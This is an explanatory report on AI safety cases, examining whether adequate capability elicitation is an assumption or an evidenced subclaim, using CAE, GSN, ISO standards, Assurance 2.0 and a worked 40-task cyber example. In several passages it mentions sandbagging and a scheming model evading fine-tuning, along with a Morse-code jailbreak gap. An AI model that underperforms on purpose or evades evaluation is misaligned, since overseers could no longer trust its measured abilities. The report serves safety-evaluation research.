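# Elicitation adequacy in AI safety cases: assumption or evidenced subclaim

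## Why does a finding of inability depend on elicitation?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to aviation, railways, defence and self-driving cars. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. An independent reviewer then checks it, and a board or regulator decides. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed the same procedure for the most capable AI models. Reviewers would presume a system unsafe until the developer convinced them otherwise. Critics say the method creates false confidence because a good case is hard to write and check. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence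 that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

The simplest case a developer can make for an AI model's safety is that the model cannot do the harm in question. This inability argument claims that the model would be harmless even without safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well although it could do harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) explains the difference with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is in jail (control), does not steal (trustworthiness), or is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability).

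Inability arguments are more common than formal safety cases. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* that anyone who cites capability tests to show that a model is safe is already making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down.

What a model can do in such a test depends heavily on how evaluators set it up. Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's abilities after training. The easiest method is to write a better prompt, such as one that asks the model to break a task into steps. Evaluators can also give the model tools, such as a command line or an internet connection, let it work for hours instead of minutes, or let it try a task many times and keep the best answer. They can build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it memory, retries and control over many steps.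 Some scaffolds have several copies of a model criticise each other's work. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. An evaluator who skips such elicitation has in effect tested a weaker model than the one an attacker might use.

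### From a low score to a missing ability

An invented example shows the inference at work. Evaluators give a model a cyber test of 40 tasks. They have decided beforehand that 16 solved tasks would indicate danger. The model solves 6. No such test exists, and all three numbers are made up. The developer wants to conclude that the model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks, and the reasoning has to run like this:

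1. The model scored below the threshold: 6 solved tasks against 16.
2. The tasks represent the real capability, so that a model able to help with serious attacks could solve at least 16 of them.
3. The test drew out what the model can do.
4. Therefore the model lacks the capability.

Without the premise that elicitation was adequate, the score shows only that the model solved 6 tasks the way these evaluators ran it. If the model could have solved 25 with a better setup, the conclusion that it lacks the ability would be false, even though the score would still be 6 and the tasks would still be good ones. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) states that tests of dangerous capabilities rely on the assumption that the model is doing the task as well as it can.

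A bare 6 leaves a good deal open:

- The evaluators may have allowed one attempt per task, where an attacker would make fifty.
- Runs may have hit their time limit while the model was still making progress.
- A tool may have been broken, or the model may never have worked out how to call it.
- The model may have refused some tasks, and the evaluators may have counted each refusal as a failure.
- A scaffold that keeps notes between steps might have rescued the longer tasks.
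- Fine-tuning on a few hundred worked solutions might have raised the score, and perhaps nobody tried it.
- The model may have underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Extra attempts alone could take the model past the threshold of 16 solved tasks. Suppose each new try at any of the 34 failed tasks has a 5% chance of success. Ten tries then give the model a 40% chance per task (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 14 more solved tasks on average, for a total near 20. Someone has to decide before the test whether solving 20 tasks when allowed ten tries should count as dangerous, since the evaluators may have chosen 16 with a single try in mind. But an attacker can often see at once whether a break-in worked, and so loses little by trying again.

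Clymer and colleagues note that to show a model has a dangerous ability, a developer need only demonstrate it on an array of tasks. But when a model fails a task, it is always possible either that it could not do the task or that the evaluators did not get it to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after release. That was arguably more a hole in the safeguards than a hidden ability, but the difficulty is the same, because nobody had tried the input that worked.

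How far should a failed search lower anyone's suspicion? It depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's laboratory, puts this into a formula. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure brings out the harmful result when the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so when the model is not. If the result fails to appear, the odds that the model is dangerous shrink by the factor

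(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose two teams, one careful and one hurried, run the 40-task test. If the model is dangerous, the careful team has a 90% chance of getting it to 16 tasks, and the hurried team has a 20% chance. If the model is harmless, either team has a 5% chance of wrongly getting it to 16. Both teams start from even odds that the model is dangerous, and both see it fall short of 16. The careful team's result multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.95, which lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 10%. The hurried team's result multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, which lowers the probability only to about 46%. The hurried team has learned very little, even though both teams may report identical scores.

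Repeating the test may add little evidence, because under Kaur's formula evidence accumulates over runs only when they are roughly independent. If the same broken tool spoils ten runs, the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The arithmetic treats every score below 16 alike, but a 6 is more reassuring than a 15. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is far from the dangerous level, and the AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores near the threshold. But the margin also depends on the elicitation premise, because judging whether a gap of ten tasks is enough requires some idea of how many tasks better elicitation would add. If it might add twelve, the gap is too small.

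*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of strength between score and conclusion in a real safety case. The case is Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. One branch of the argument concerns stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The reviewers judged that the low scores moderately support the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Not all of that drop comes from elicitation, because the reviewers also doubted how well the tasks carry over to real use. Their reading is also adversarial, since they had little contact with DeepMind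 and deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe. But they could not tell whether the "AI model" in the case meant only the language model or also the tools, memory and scaffold around it, and that complaint bears directly on the elicitation premise.

### Enough elicitation for whom?

Nobody can try every prompt and scaffold, so the demand that a test draw out "what the model can do" needs a limit, which depends on the threat. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls for elicitation to the fullest extent that the risk model requires, where a risk model names an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. Elicitation is therefore adequate when it goes far enough for a low score to show that the AI model lacks the ability relevant to that risk.

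Suppose the evaluators in the 40-task example wrote decent prompts and used a scaffold that anyone can download. Their score of 6 is then fair evidence of what a novice with a subscription could achieve, since the novice could hardly do better. It is poor evidence of what a state could achieve, because a state can pay engineers to improve the scaffold for months and can fine-tune the model if it obtains the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on, which the evaluators cannot access however hard they try. They propose setting the danger threshold low enough that a model below it would still lack a dangerous capability after an attacker improved it somewhat.

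Attackers differ in skill and knowledge as well as money. The AI Security Institute distinguishes between their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and recognise a good answer) and their access to computing power. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's capstone paper, adds organisation and time horizon, and criticises pre-release assessments for routinely leaving all these factors implicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one developer whose framework promises to scale elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers. The graders gave it 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources the developer had in mind. Without that detail, a reviewer cannot tell which attackers the tests represent.

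Developers of the most capable models have begun to doubt that they can rule a capability out. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with the skill can fine-tune it, and the developer can't monitor or stop them. A score of 6 from a test without fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence of inability for a model with public weights than for one that users can reach only through the developer's own service.

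Goemans and colleagues also advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a model too weak for basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern in the others. That works if a novice and a state would get the same performance out of the model, but a skilled attacker elicits more than a novice does. If the evaluators stopped at a novice's level of effort, a low score cannot support a conclusion about what a state could do with the model.

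### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers have notations for laying out such reasoning so that a reviewer can inspect each step. Goemans and colleagues use one called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

A claim is a statement about the world that the writers want the reader to accept. The top claim in the invented case might be "the model cannot raise a novice to the level of a trained attacker". Nobody can check that directly, so the writers support it with a lower claim that they can check, "the model solves fewer than 16 of the 40 tasks". The evidence is what supports the lowest claims, here the records of the runs and the score of 6.

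In CAE, an "argument" is a single step that lets the writers support one claim with others, rather than the whole case, as in ordinary speech. Some arguments split a broad claim into parts, as when a developer divides cyber risk into kinds of attack. The argument in the example replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a test.

Such a swap is sound only under certain conditions, which the safety case's writers state beside the link as side-claims in CAE. The example needs one side-claim that the 40 tasks resemble real attacks closely enough, and another that the evaluators got at least as much out of the model as a novice could. The writers may support a side-claim with evidence, like any other subclaim, or leave it as an assumption.

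A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a link might fail. An example is "The evaluators stopped every run after ten minutes, so the 6 may reflect the time limit." *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a real defeater against a safety case that adopts part of DeepMind's argument. It states that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capacity for stealth that the evaluated model did not have. The paper's table marks this defeater as acknowledged, still open and high. The safety case can tolerate such open defeaters because it relies mainly on safeguards. According to the paper, many of the defeaters in the table would defeat an inability argument that stood alone.

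## How does an assumption differ from a subclaim in a safety case?

The developer in the 40-task example has to decide whether to present "capabilities were adequately elicited" as a subclaim or an assumption. If it is a subclaim, the developer has to support it with evidence, such as records of the scaffolds the team tried, and the reviewer has to judge whether that evidence is good enough. The developer can state an assumption without evidence, which leaves the reviewer to decide from general knowledge whether to believe it.

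Calling a statement an assumption rather than a subclaim makes almost no difference to the logic of a safety case. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) argues that assumptions differ little from other subclaims, because a claim needs all of its supporting subclaims to be true. If the evaluators under-elicited the model, the inability argument fails whether the developer called adequate elicitation an assumption or a subclaim.

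Rushby does consider one reason to treat assumptions specially: other statements may make no sense without them. For example, x/y > 3 means nothing if y is 0. In his engineering example, engineers show that an aircraft part is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, but they also need to assume that the aircraft has no other mode. He suggests reading each subclaim assuming that the ones listed before it are true. Assumptions can then simply be listed first, and no two subclaims can support each other circularly.

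So the choice of label mostly decides who has to do the work. The notations differ in how much work they ask for.

### How the notations treat the two

In CAE, an author can either support a side-claim or assume it. Rushby describes CAE's "blocks", which are ready-made argument steps, each with the conditions that make it valid. For instance, a step that splits a claim into parts is valid only if the parts cover the whole claim. Rushby calls these conditions assumptions.

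CAE is just as permissive about what sits at the bottom of an argument. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra's *The future of goal-based assurance cases* describes the approach of Adelard, the consultancy that developed CAE, in which the evidence for a claim can be facts, assumptions or sub-claims. An author may therefore put "capabilities were adequately elicited" where a reviewer would expect test records. But a side-claim has a fixed place in the diagram, beside the inference from the low score to the missing ability, so a reviewer can see if nothing supports it and ask why.

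The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a separate symbol for assumptions. Authors break goals (GSN's word for claims) into sub-goals until they can point to evidence, and they attach context, justifications and assumptions as they go. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, the manual of a diagramming tool, describes an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so a reviewer who sees the symbol knows that the author left out the support on purpose.

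A GSN assumption is still a claim. Volunteers at the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintain GSN, and SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification Version 2.2* (2021) explains how to convert diagrams into a common data format. In that format, an assumption becomes an ordinary claim with its status set to "assumed". According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), anyone may now attach a challenge to any element of the diagram, including an assumption, and cross the element out if the challenge succeeds.

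The same slides contain a sample argument about software in a larger system, such as an aircraft's brakes. The argument includes an assumption that engineers have correctly identified all the system's hazards. It also includes a goal that they have completely and correctly identified the ways the software may contribute to each hazard, which is supported in a separate argument. Both statements, like elicitation adequacy, are about whether somebody searched hard enough, but only the goal is supported. Rushby complained in 2015, before this version came out, that the exact meaning of GSN's assumption symbol was not well defined.

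ISO/IEC 15026-2 is the international standard for assurance cases, the wider family that includes safety cases. It prescribes a structure and leaves the notation to the author. The 2022 edition replaced ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), but the older text draws the line between an assumption and a subclaim more exactly. An explanatory figure in the version that IEEE (2011) adopted defines an assurance case as four things:

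a = (c, j, es, g)

Here c is the claim, j is the reason for choosing that claim, es is a set of evidence, and g is the argument that leads from es to c. es may contain facts, data, objects, bare claims and other complete assurance cases. A bare claim in es is an assumption. To turn it into a supported subclaim, the author replaces it with a smaller assurance case that argues for it. In the 40-task example, es would contain the run records and the bare claim "capabilities were adequately elicited". To support that claim, the developer would replace it with a smaller case whose c is the same claim and whose es contains the elicitation records.

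In the figure, an assumption is a proposition without any reason why it is true, but the binding clause on assumptions in the 2011 edition requires "a claim and a reason for it". If evidence does not fully support the assumption, the author must also give the basis for estimating its uncertainty and attach any evidence that partly supports or contradicts it. Suppose a colleague of the evaluators had once solved 11 of the 40 tasks with a different scaffold. The developer could still assume that elicitation was adequate, but would have to include that result in the safety case.

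Some assumptions are exempt from these duties because they only restate a limit on the claim. The developer could narrow the top claim to "the model cannot raise a novice to the level of a trained attacker if the novice uses the evaluators' own prompts and scaffold". Elicitation is then adequate for that claim by construction, and the assumption has zero uncertainty under the standard. But the claim no longer covers a novice who downloads a better scaffold, and whoever decides on the release has to notice that.

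The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has no separate clause on assumptions. It defines a "basic assumption" as one from a collection of claims that the assurance cases in a field share, and compares such a collection to the axioms of a formal system. Elicitation adequacy can hardly be one of these, because it depends on what one team did with one model. It fits better in the record that the standard requires for each item of evidence. That record has four fields, which the 40-task developer might fill in like this:

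- **Artefact:** the logs of the runs and the score of 6.
- **Scope:** this version of the model, on these 40 tasks.
- **Uncertainty:** how far the score varies between runs, and how far to trust the people who measured it.
- **Assumptions:** "capabilities were adequately elicited".

Neither the definition of a basic assumption nor the fourth field requires a reason. The 2022 edition also treats an assurance case as incomplete if its main argument contains an "undeveloped argument", a placeholder for support still to come. On a plain reading, this wrongly favors a developer who enters adequacy in the fourth field over one who writes it as a subclaim, when neither has evidence for it yet, because only the subclaim makes the safety case incomplete. The standard places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so it is up to the reviewer to notice that the complete case has no more evidence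 of adequacy than the incomplete one.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0. They want each step of a safety case to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Most steps in ordinary safety cases are inductive, so the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. In his slides *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, Bloomfield (2024) closes this gap with side-conditions that a reviewer can check.

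For the 40-task test, let U mean "the model can raise a novice to the level of a trained attacker", E "elicitation was adequate", and S the number of solved tasks. The deductive version of the step is:

1. If U and E are both true, then S ≥ 16.
2. E is true.
3. S = 6.
4. Therefore U is false.

Without line 2, the conclusion no longer follows. The other lines imply only that U or E is false, so either the model is weak or the test was weak. Line 1 contains the other side-claim, that the tasks represent real attacks well enough.

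The deductive form does not make E true. Bloomfield separates the validity of the reasoning, which people can check by its form, from the credibility of the evidence and reasoning, which they have to weigh. An author can also easily make the step valid by adding the side-claim "if the score is low, the model lacks the ability", but this hides the question of elicitation again. The method helps only if the side-claim is specific enough that someone could show it is wrong.

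Under Assurance 2.0, people should therefore search actively for defeaters. They should keep each defeater in the safety case after resolving it, so that evaluators can see which ones were considered, and should value variety and importance over number. For E, a defeater might be "a free scaffold that came out last month solves twice as many tasks". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a cyber inability argument and recommends that people outside the company join the search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

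Some doubts will remain, which Bloomfield calls residual doubts. They include defeaters that might be valid and steps that nobody managed to make deductive. The developer has to assess the risk in each one, both how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. A bare assumption, such as "we assume adequate elicitation", doesn't require this assessment. If the developer instead records "attackers may have better scaffolds than ours" as a residual doubt, they have to estimate how much better, and what those attackers could then do.

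Bloomfield also drafts a closing statement in which the evaluator declares, among other things, that they have identified what evidence could disprove the case. This is hard to do for a claim about elicitation. For the 40-task test, one example of such evidence would be an outsider getting the same model to complete 16 tasks with tools that a novice could find. If no result would count against E, E is too vague to support the conclusion.

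### Arguing for confidence somewhere else

A developer can also support elicitation adequacy in a second argument, separate from the main one. Safety engineers call the result an assured safety argument, an idea Hawkins developed with Tim Kelly and others. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes a risk argument from a confidence argument. The risk argument explains why the system's hazards are under control. For an insulin pump, these hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument, for example that sound tools and processes produced the evidence.

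In GSN, a small black square called an assurance claim point links an element or connection in the main argument to the confidence argument for it. According to the SCSC slides, the square can also be placed on an assumption. "Capabilities were adequately elicited" can therefore be an assumption in the main argument and a fully supported claim in the confidence argument.

Hawkins wants the separation because most safety cases mix the two kinds of argument, and readers then lose track of the main argument about risk among claims about staff competence and process. He connects this with the official criticism of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Bishop and colleagues had proposed a similar split for CAE, with one tree of claims about the system and another about the quality of the safety case itself.

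It is less clear whether elicitation belongs in the risk argument or the confidence argument. Hawkins' rule requires every claim in the risk argument to be about a property of the system and to play a direct part in the causal chain leading to the hazard. "The evaluators elicited the model adequately" is about the evaluators, so it goes into the confidence argument. But the developer could also write "no prompt or scaffold within a novice's reach gets the model to 16 tasks", which goes into the risk argument because it is about the model and bears directly on the harm. The two claims serve nearly the same purpose, yet under this rule the wording determines whether someone who reads only the main argument sees a claim or a black square.

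Hawkins also disagrees with Bloomfield and Rushby about the main argument itself. Hawkins accepts that safety arguments are mostly inductive, and puts the reasons for trusting a step outside the main argument. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby put the condition into the step as a premise. Hawkins' arrangement seems more readable for an insulin pump, because the main argument still contains plenty of engineering. An inability argument contains much less, and moving elicitation adequacy out of it leaves little more than a low score and a claim that the tasks are realistic.

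### From unstated to independently checked

With these options, the choice looks more like a scale than a yes-or-no question. The table shows the same sentence at six points on that scale. The wording and numbers are invented, like the test.

| Degree of support | What the developer writes | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | "The model solved 6 of 40 tasks and therefore lacks the ability." | Notice the gap without help |
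| Stated without support | "We assume that capabilities were adequately elicited." | Accept or reject it from general knowledge |
| Stated with a reason | "We assume that capabilities were adequately elicited, because we used the scaffold that worked best on our previous model." | Ask whether the reason is a good one |
| Supported by someone's assertion | "Our head of evaluations judges that capabilities were adequately elicited." | Ask how competent and how independent that person is |
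| Supported by evidence | "Capabilities were adequately elicited. The appendix gives the scores for five scaffolds and the transcripts of all failed runs." | Read the records and look for mistakes |
| Supported by evidence that an independent party checked | "Capabilities were adequately elicited. An outside team examined our records, reran the test with its own scaffold and solved 7 tasks." | Ask how much time and access the outside team had |

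An unstated premise is the hardest to deal with, because a reviewer has to think of it before objecting to it. Once the developer has written it down, a reviewer can question it. *Key Assumption Check*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, treats any unsupported claim as an assumption that somebody must justify. It asks how confident the author is and why, what might undermine the assumption, and whether it was truer in the past than it is now. A developer who answers these questions has given a reason for the assumption, which is the minimum that the 2011 edition of the ISO standard required.

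People easily mistake an assertion for evidence. A sample claim in the 2022 edition reads "All hazards are considered appropriately managed by safety panel." This claim is about what the panel thinks, so it can be true even if some hazard is not managed appropriately. The sentence about the head of evaluations has the same weakness, because that person can sincerely believe the elicitation is adequate and be wrong. Their opinion can still have some value. The standard calls for authors to record a source's credibility, including its trustworthiness and competence, along with the evidence, and an evaluator who has seen many models fail for trivial reasons is a more credible source than most.

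More support also doesn't guarantee a better test. A team can thoroughly document a weak effort, and an outside team with two days and the same broken tool will confirm the weak result. The scale measures how much a reviewer can find out about the elicitation, which may include that it was poor.

### Why every safety case ends in assumptions

Evidence about elicitation can itself be questioned. Suppose the developer supports adequacy with the scores of five scaffolds, and the scores level off after the third. A reviewer may ask whether the five were varied enough to find what a sixth might. The developer can answer with an expert's comparison of the scaffolds, and the reviewer can ask how the expert knows. The reviewer may also ask whether the logs are complete, then whether the logging software works, then who tested it.

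The 2011 edition requires support for every claim and forbids any claim from supporting itself, even indirectly. Since a safety case is finite, each chain of support has to end in something the case doesn't argue for. This applies even to chains that end in evidence, because the 2022 edition gives each item of evidence its own field for assumptions.

Sometimes one team can assume a claim and leave another team to argue for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* deals with safety cases for several connected systems. It lets safety case writers record how the systems affect each other either as an assumption or within the argument. If they record it as an assumption, the neighbouring system's team can argue for it in its own safety case. A developer who buys a cyber test from an outside supplier might likewise assume that the tasks are solvable and refer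 the reviewer to the supplier's proof.

Rushby's general answer to where the argument should stop is that resources are finite and it seems reasonable to spend them in proportion to the risk. A note in the 2011 edition is more specific and recommends assumptions with "one or more" of these characteristics: they have low uncertainty or low risk, they have a weak effect on the argument or on the consequences, or they are few in number. "The clock on the test server was right" qualifies easily, since it is probably true and hardly anything depends on it. "Capabilities were adequately elicited" fits poorly, because the developer can't be sure of it and the conclusion fails if it is false. It could still qualify on number alone, since a safety case might contain no other assumption.

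A developer who breaks the argument down one or two levels further ends up with narrower assumptions. For example, "No scaffold that was public on the day of the test would have solved more than 10 of the tasks" is still an assumption if nobody has tried every such scaffold, but a reviewer who doubts it can download one and run the test.

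## What does the argument look like when adequacy is a subclaim?

Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the AI Security Institute, break the argument down this way in their cyber template. The template is for an imaginary AI system, so it shows where each piece of evidence would go without containing any. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Elicitation comes in near the bottom, where the developer wants to draw a conclusion from a test score.

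The template's argument concerns a single attacker throughout, a "technical non-expert" such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The system counts as dangerous if it makes this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Evaluators test it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The runs are automated, but a person watches them and can step in with a better prompt or a change to the scaffold. The evaluators can vary this help to look for the smallest amount the model needs to succeed.

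### Splitting the claim

The developer of the 40-task test could fill in the relevant part of the template like this:

- C7.1: "The model solved 6 tasks, fewer than the 16 that would indicate danger."
- C7.x: "The evaluators did not under-elicit the model."
  - C8.1: "There was no prosaic under-elicitation."
  - C8.2: "There was no sandbagging."
  - C8.x: "Prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only key sources of under-elicitation."

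C7.1 is only a claim about what happened. The test result and a second look at it by someone checking for errors (E7.1) support the claim. Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to this template in a 2025 paper, say that C7.1 follows deductively from such evidence, so a reviewer can give it a probability of 1.

The letter x marks a side-claim. C7.x belongs to the step from the model's ability to its score, and Goemans and colleagues could have left it as an assumption. Instead they add an argument, A7, that splits it into the two claims below it, with C8.x to vouch for the split. (Their prose once labels prosaic under-elicitation C7.1, which is the number of the score claim, but they clearly mean C8.1.)

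Most of the evidence supports C8.1. The main item is a report on how the evaluators elicited the model, with transcripts of individual runs, all of which an independent reviewer should examine (E8.1). Under the same label, Goemans and colleagues accept two less direct signs of a decent effort. One is that the team followed outside guidelines, such as those of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The other is a good result in an audit of the company's quality management, for instance against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

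The evaluators should also monitor the results other people get from similar models (E8.2). They can check public leaderboards for AI agents, such as SWE-bench for programming and Cybench for hacking, as well as GitHub and new research papers. If someone posts a scaffold that works much better on a comparable model, the team behind the 40-task test should try it before relying on its result of 6.

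Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of solved tasks (E8.3) supports both C8.1 and C8.2. It shows that the evaluators did more than write prompts. It may also bring out an ability the model was holding back, because it trains the model to imitate successful solutions.

### When to stop

C8.1 needs a point at which the evaluators may stop eliciting. Goemans and colleagues describe one for their most demanding standard, state-of-the-art elicitation. The evaluators improve the prompts, the scaffold and the fine-tuning over several rounds on a development set, a group of tasks they set aside for tuning their methods. They stop when they see no more spurious failures and further effort starts to bring diminishing returns. A spurious failure is one unrelated to ability, such as when the model finds the hidden string but submits it in the wrong format. Ideally, the evaluators would continue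 as long as any known approach would predictably bring a large improvement.

Suppose the developer of the 40-task test keeps 20 similar tasks as a development set. In the first round, the model solves none of them, and the transcripts show that a tool was cutting off long outputs. Once the tool is fixed, the model solves 2. Adding a scaffold that keeps notes raises this to 3, and two more rounds of better prompts leave it at 3. The evaluators then stop and run the 40 real tasks, and the model solves 6.

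The basic rule allows them to stop, since the spurious failures are gone and the returns have diminished. But the score levelled off while they were rewriting prompts, and they never tried fine-tuning. Under the ideal version of the rule, they would have continued, because fine-tuning is a known approach that can improve performance dramatically.

Even the ideal version leaves "large" undefined. A sensible definition would depend on the model's distance from the threshold. With a threshold of 16 tasks, an approach that might add two hardly matters for a model that solves 6, but it could take a model that solves 15 past the threshold. The developer could also commit to a rule in advance, such as stopping only after three different kinds of improvement have each added less than one task. Otherwise, evaluators who expect a weak model may take the first round without gains as proof that they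 were right. Barrett and colleagues warn of similar circular reasoning in their checklist for safety case writers, in which someone builds a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability it is meant to detect.

Goemans and colleagues give the rule only for state-of-the-art elicitation, but the attacker in their own example is a data analyst with $1,000. They don't say how much elicitation is enough for this attacker, so the developer has to decide and defend the decision. Goemans and colleagues do want the report, the transcripts and the independent review in every case.

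### The defeaters

Goemans and colleagues attach three defeaters to this part of the argument:

- D8.1: Other people may have better prompts, scaffolds or tools and keep them secret, so watching public results gives an incomplete picture.
- D8.2: Fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability. A state may have better training data than the evaluators, or the evaluators' demonstrations may not suit the model.
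- D8.3: A model that schemes against its evaluators may find a way around fine-tuning.

Poor demonstrations can lead evaluators to underestimate what even an honest model can do. They might show it an expert's step-by-step method for breaking into a server, and the model might be unable to learn that method but still able to break in by a route nobody thought to demonstrate. Fine-tuning can also fail, for instance by teaching the model nothing that carries over to new tasks.

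For D8.3, Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could evade fine-tuning only after a sudden, large jump in capabilities. They suggest watching how performance changes as a family of models grows, since a smooth trend is some evidence against such a jump. In 2024, they thought the best models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and they considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse.

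They again rely on a low danger threshold to address secret enhancements and private data, so part of the support for elicitation is in another branch of the argument. The threshold has its own claim, C5.2, which is based on experiments with people and expert estimates of how well different attackers would do on the tasks. A reviewer who checks only the elicitation branch will not find out whether the threshold leaves room for better elicitation.

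A developer can also easily use the same margin twice. Suppose a state could solve 5 more tasks with a secret scaffold and 6 more with private data. If the developer deals with each defeater separately, a margin of 6 seems to cover both, and the threshold drops from 16 to 10. The model solves 6 tasks, so it still passes. But a state would use the scaffold and the data together. If the gains are additive, the threshold has to drop by 11, to 5, and the model fails.

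Goemans and colleagues leave the defeaters unresolved and say that a full safety case should set out what the developer does about each one. Assurance 2.0 requires this. Barrett and colleagues explain that a claim, and every claim above it, counts as unsupported until someone has resolved every defeater against it. If D8.1 stays open, C8.1 is unsupported, and so are C7.x and, further up, the top claim. C8.x has no defeater attached, so this rule doesn't block it, and a reviewer should therefore look hardest at the claims that nobody has challenged.

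### How likely are they?

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that each defeater holds. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Having no access to human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each one to play a role such as "Economist - Macroeconomics". The instances answered for up to five rounds, or until the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results:

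| Defeater | Estimated probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| D8.1: secret enhancements | 62% |
| D8.2: attackers' better data | 73% |
| D8.3: a model that evades fine-tuning | 19% |

The 73% is not an estimate of any real system's risk, because the template describes an imaginary system with no test results and no particular collection of private data. Whether private data undermine a result depends on how many solved tasks they add and how close the score already is to the threshold.

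The agreement within the panel doesn't help much either, because all 50 "experts" are the same model with different instructions. Across the ten runs, the estimates for these three defeaters had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues rightly count this consistency as an advantage over a vague human judgement, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often things happened better than the site's human forecasts did. Those questions had clear answers, but "attackers' data undermine the evaluation" has no clear answer until somebody specifies the evaluation. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. That may be why seven of the template's eight defeaters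 ended up between 62% and 73%, even though they deal with matters as different as secret scaffolds and companies' reluctance to shut down a product.

Barrett and colleagues are modest about the figures. They expect that more work on a real safety case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters, and for the time being they would want human experts on the panel, with or without AI models to help them. The use they have in mind for such estimates is deciding which defeater to investigate first. Among defeaters that leave the logic of the argument intact, they rank each one by a score. With equal weights it is

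(probability + impact) / effort,

where impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if someone refuted the defeater, and effort is the work needed to settle the matter. The team rates effort on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that each of the three defeaters has an impact of 0.05, and that the efforts are 0.3 for D8.1, 0.9 for D8.2 and 0.6 for D8.3. With the panel's probabilities, the scores come out at about 2.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The developer would start with secret enhancements, although private data got the higher probability, because the search for better scaffolds is so much cheaper. The order would be the same if the true probability for private data were 50% instead of 73%. For this purpose, rough numbers may be good enough.

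### Where the assumptions return

Each step in the template has its own x-claim, and Goemans and colleagues treat them quite differently:

| Side-claim | What it states | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| C1.x | The list of risk areas is complete, and their combined risk is acceptable | Assessments by third parties |
| C2.x | Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel | Nothing, because the authors consider it true by logic |
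| C3.x | The developer chose the right risk models | Outside research or outside checks |
| C4.x | The proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate | Further claims (C5.1 and C5.2) |
| C5.x | Nothing else about the proxy tasks matters | Nothing |
| C6.x | The ways of running the test fit the risk model | Expert input |
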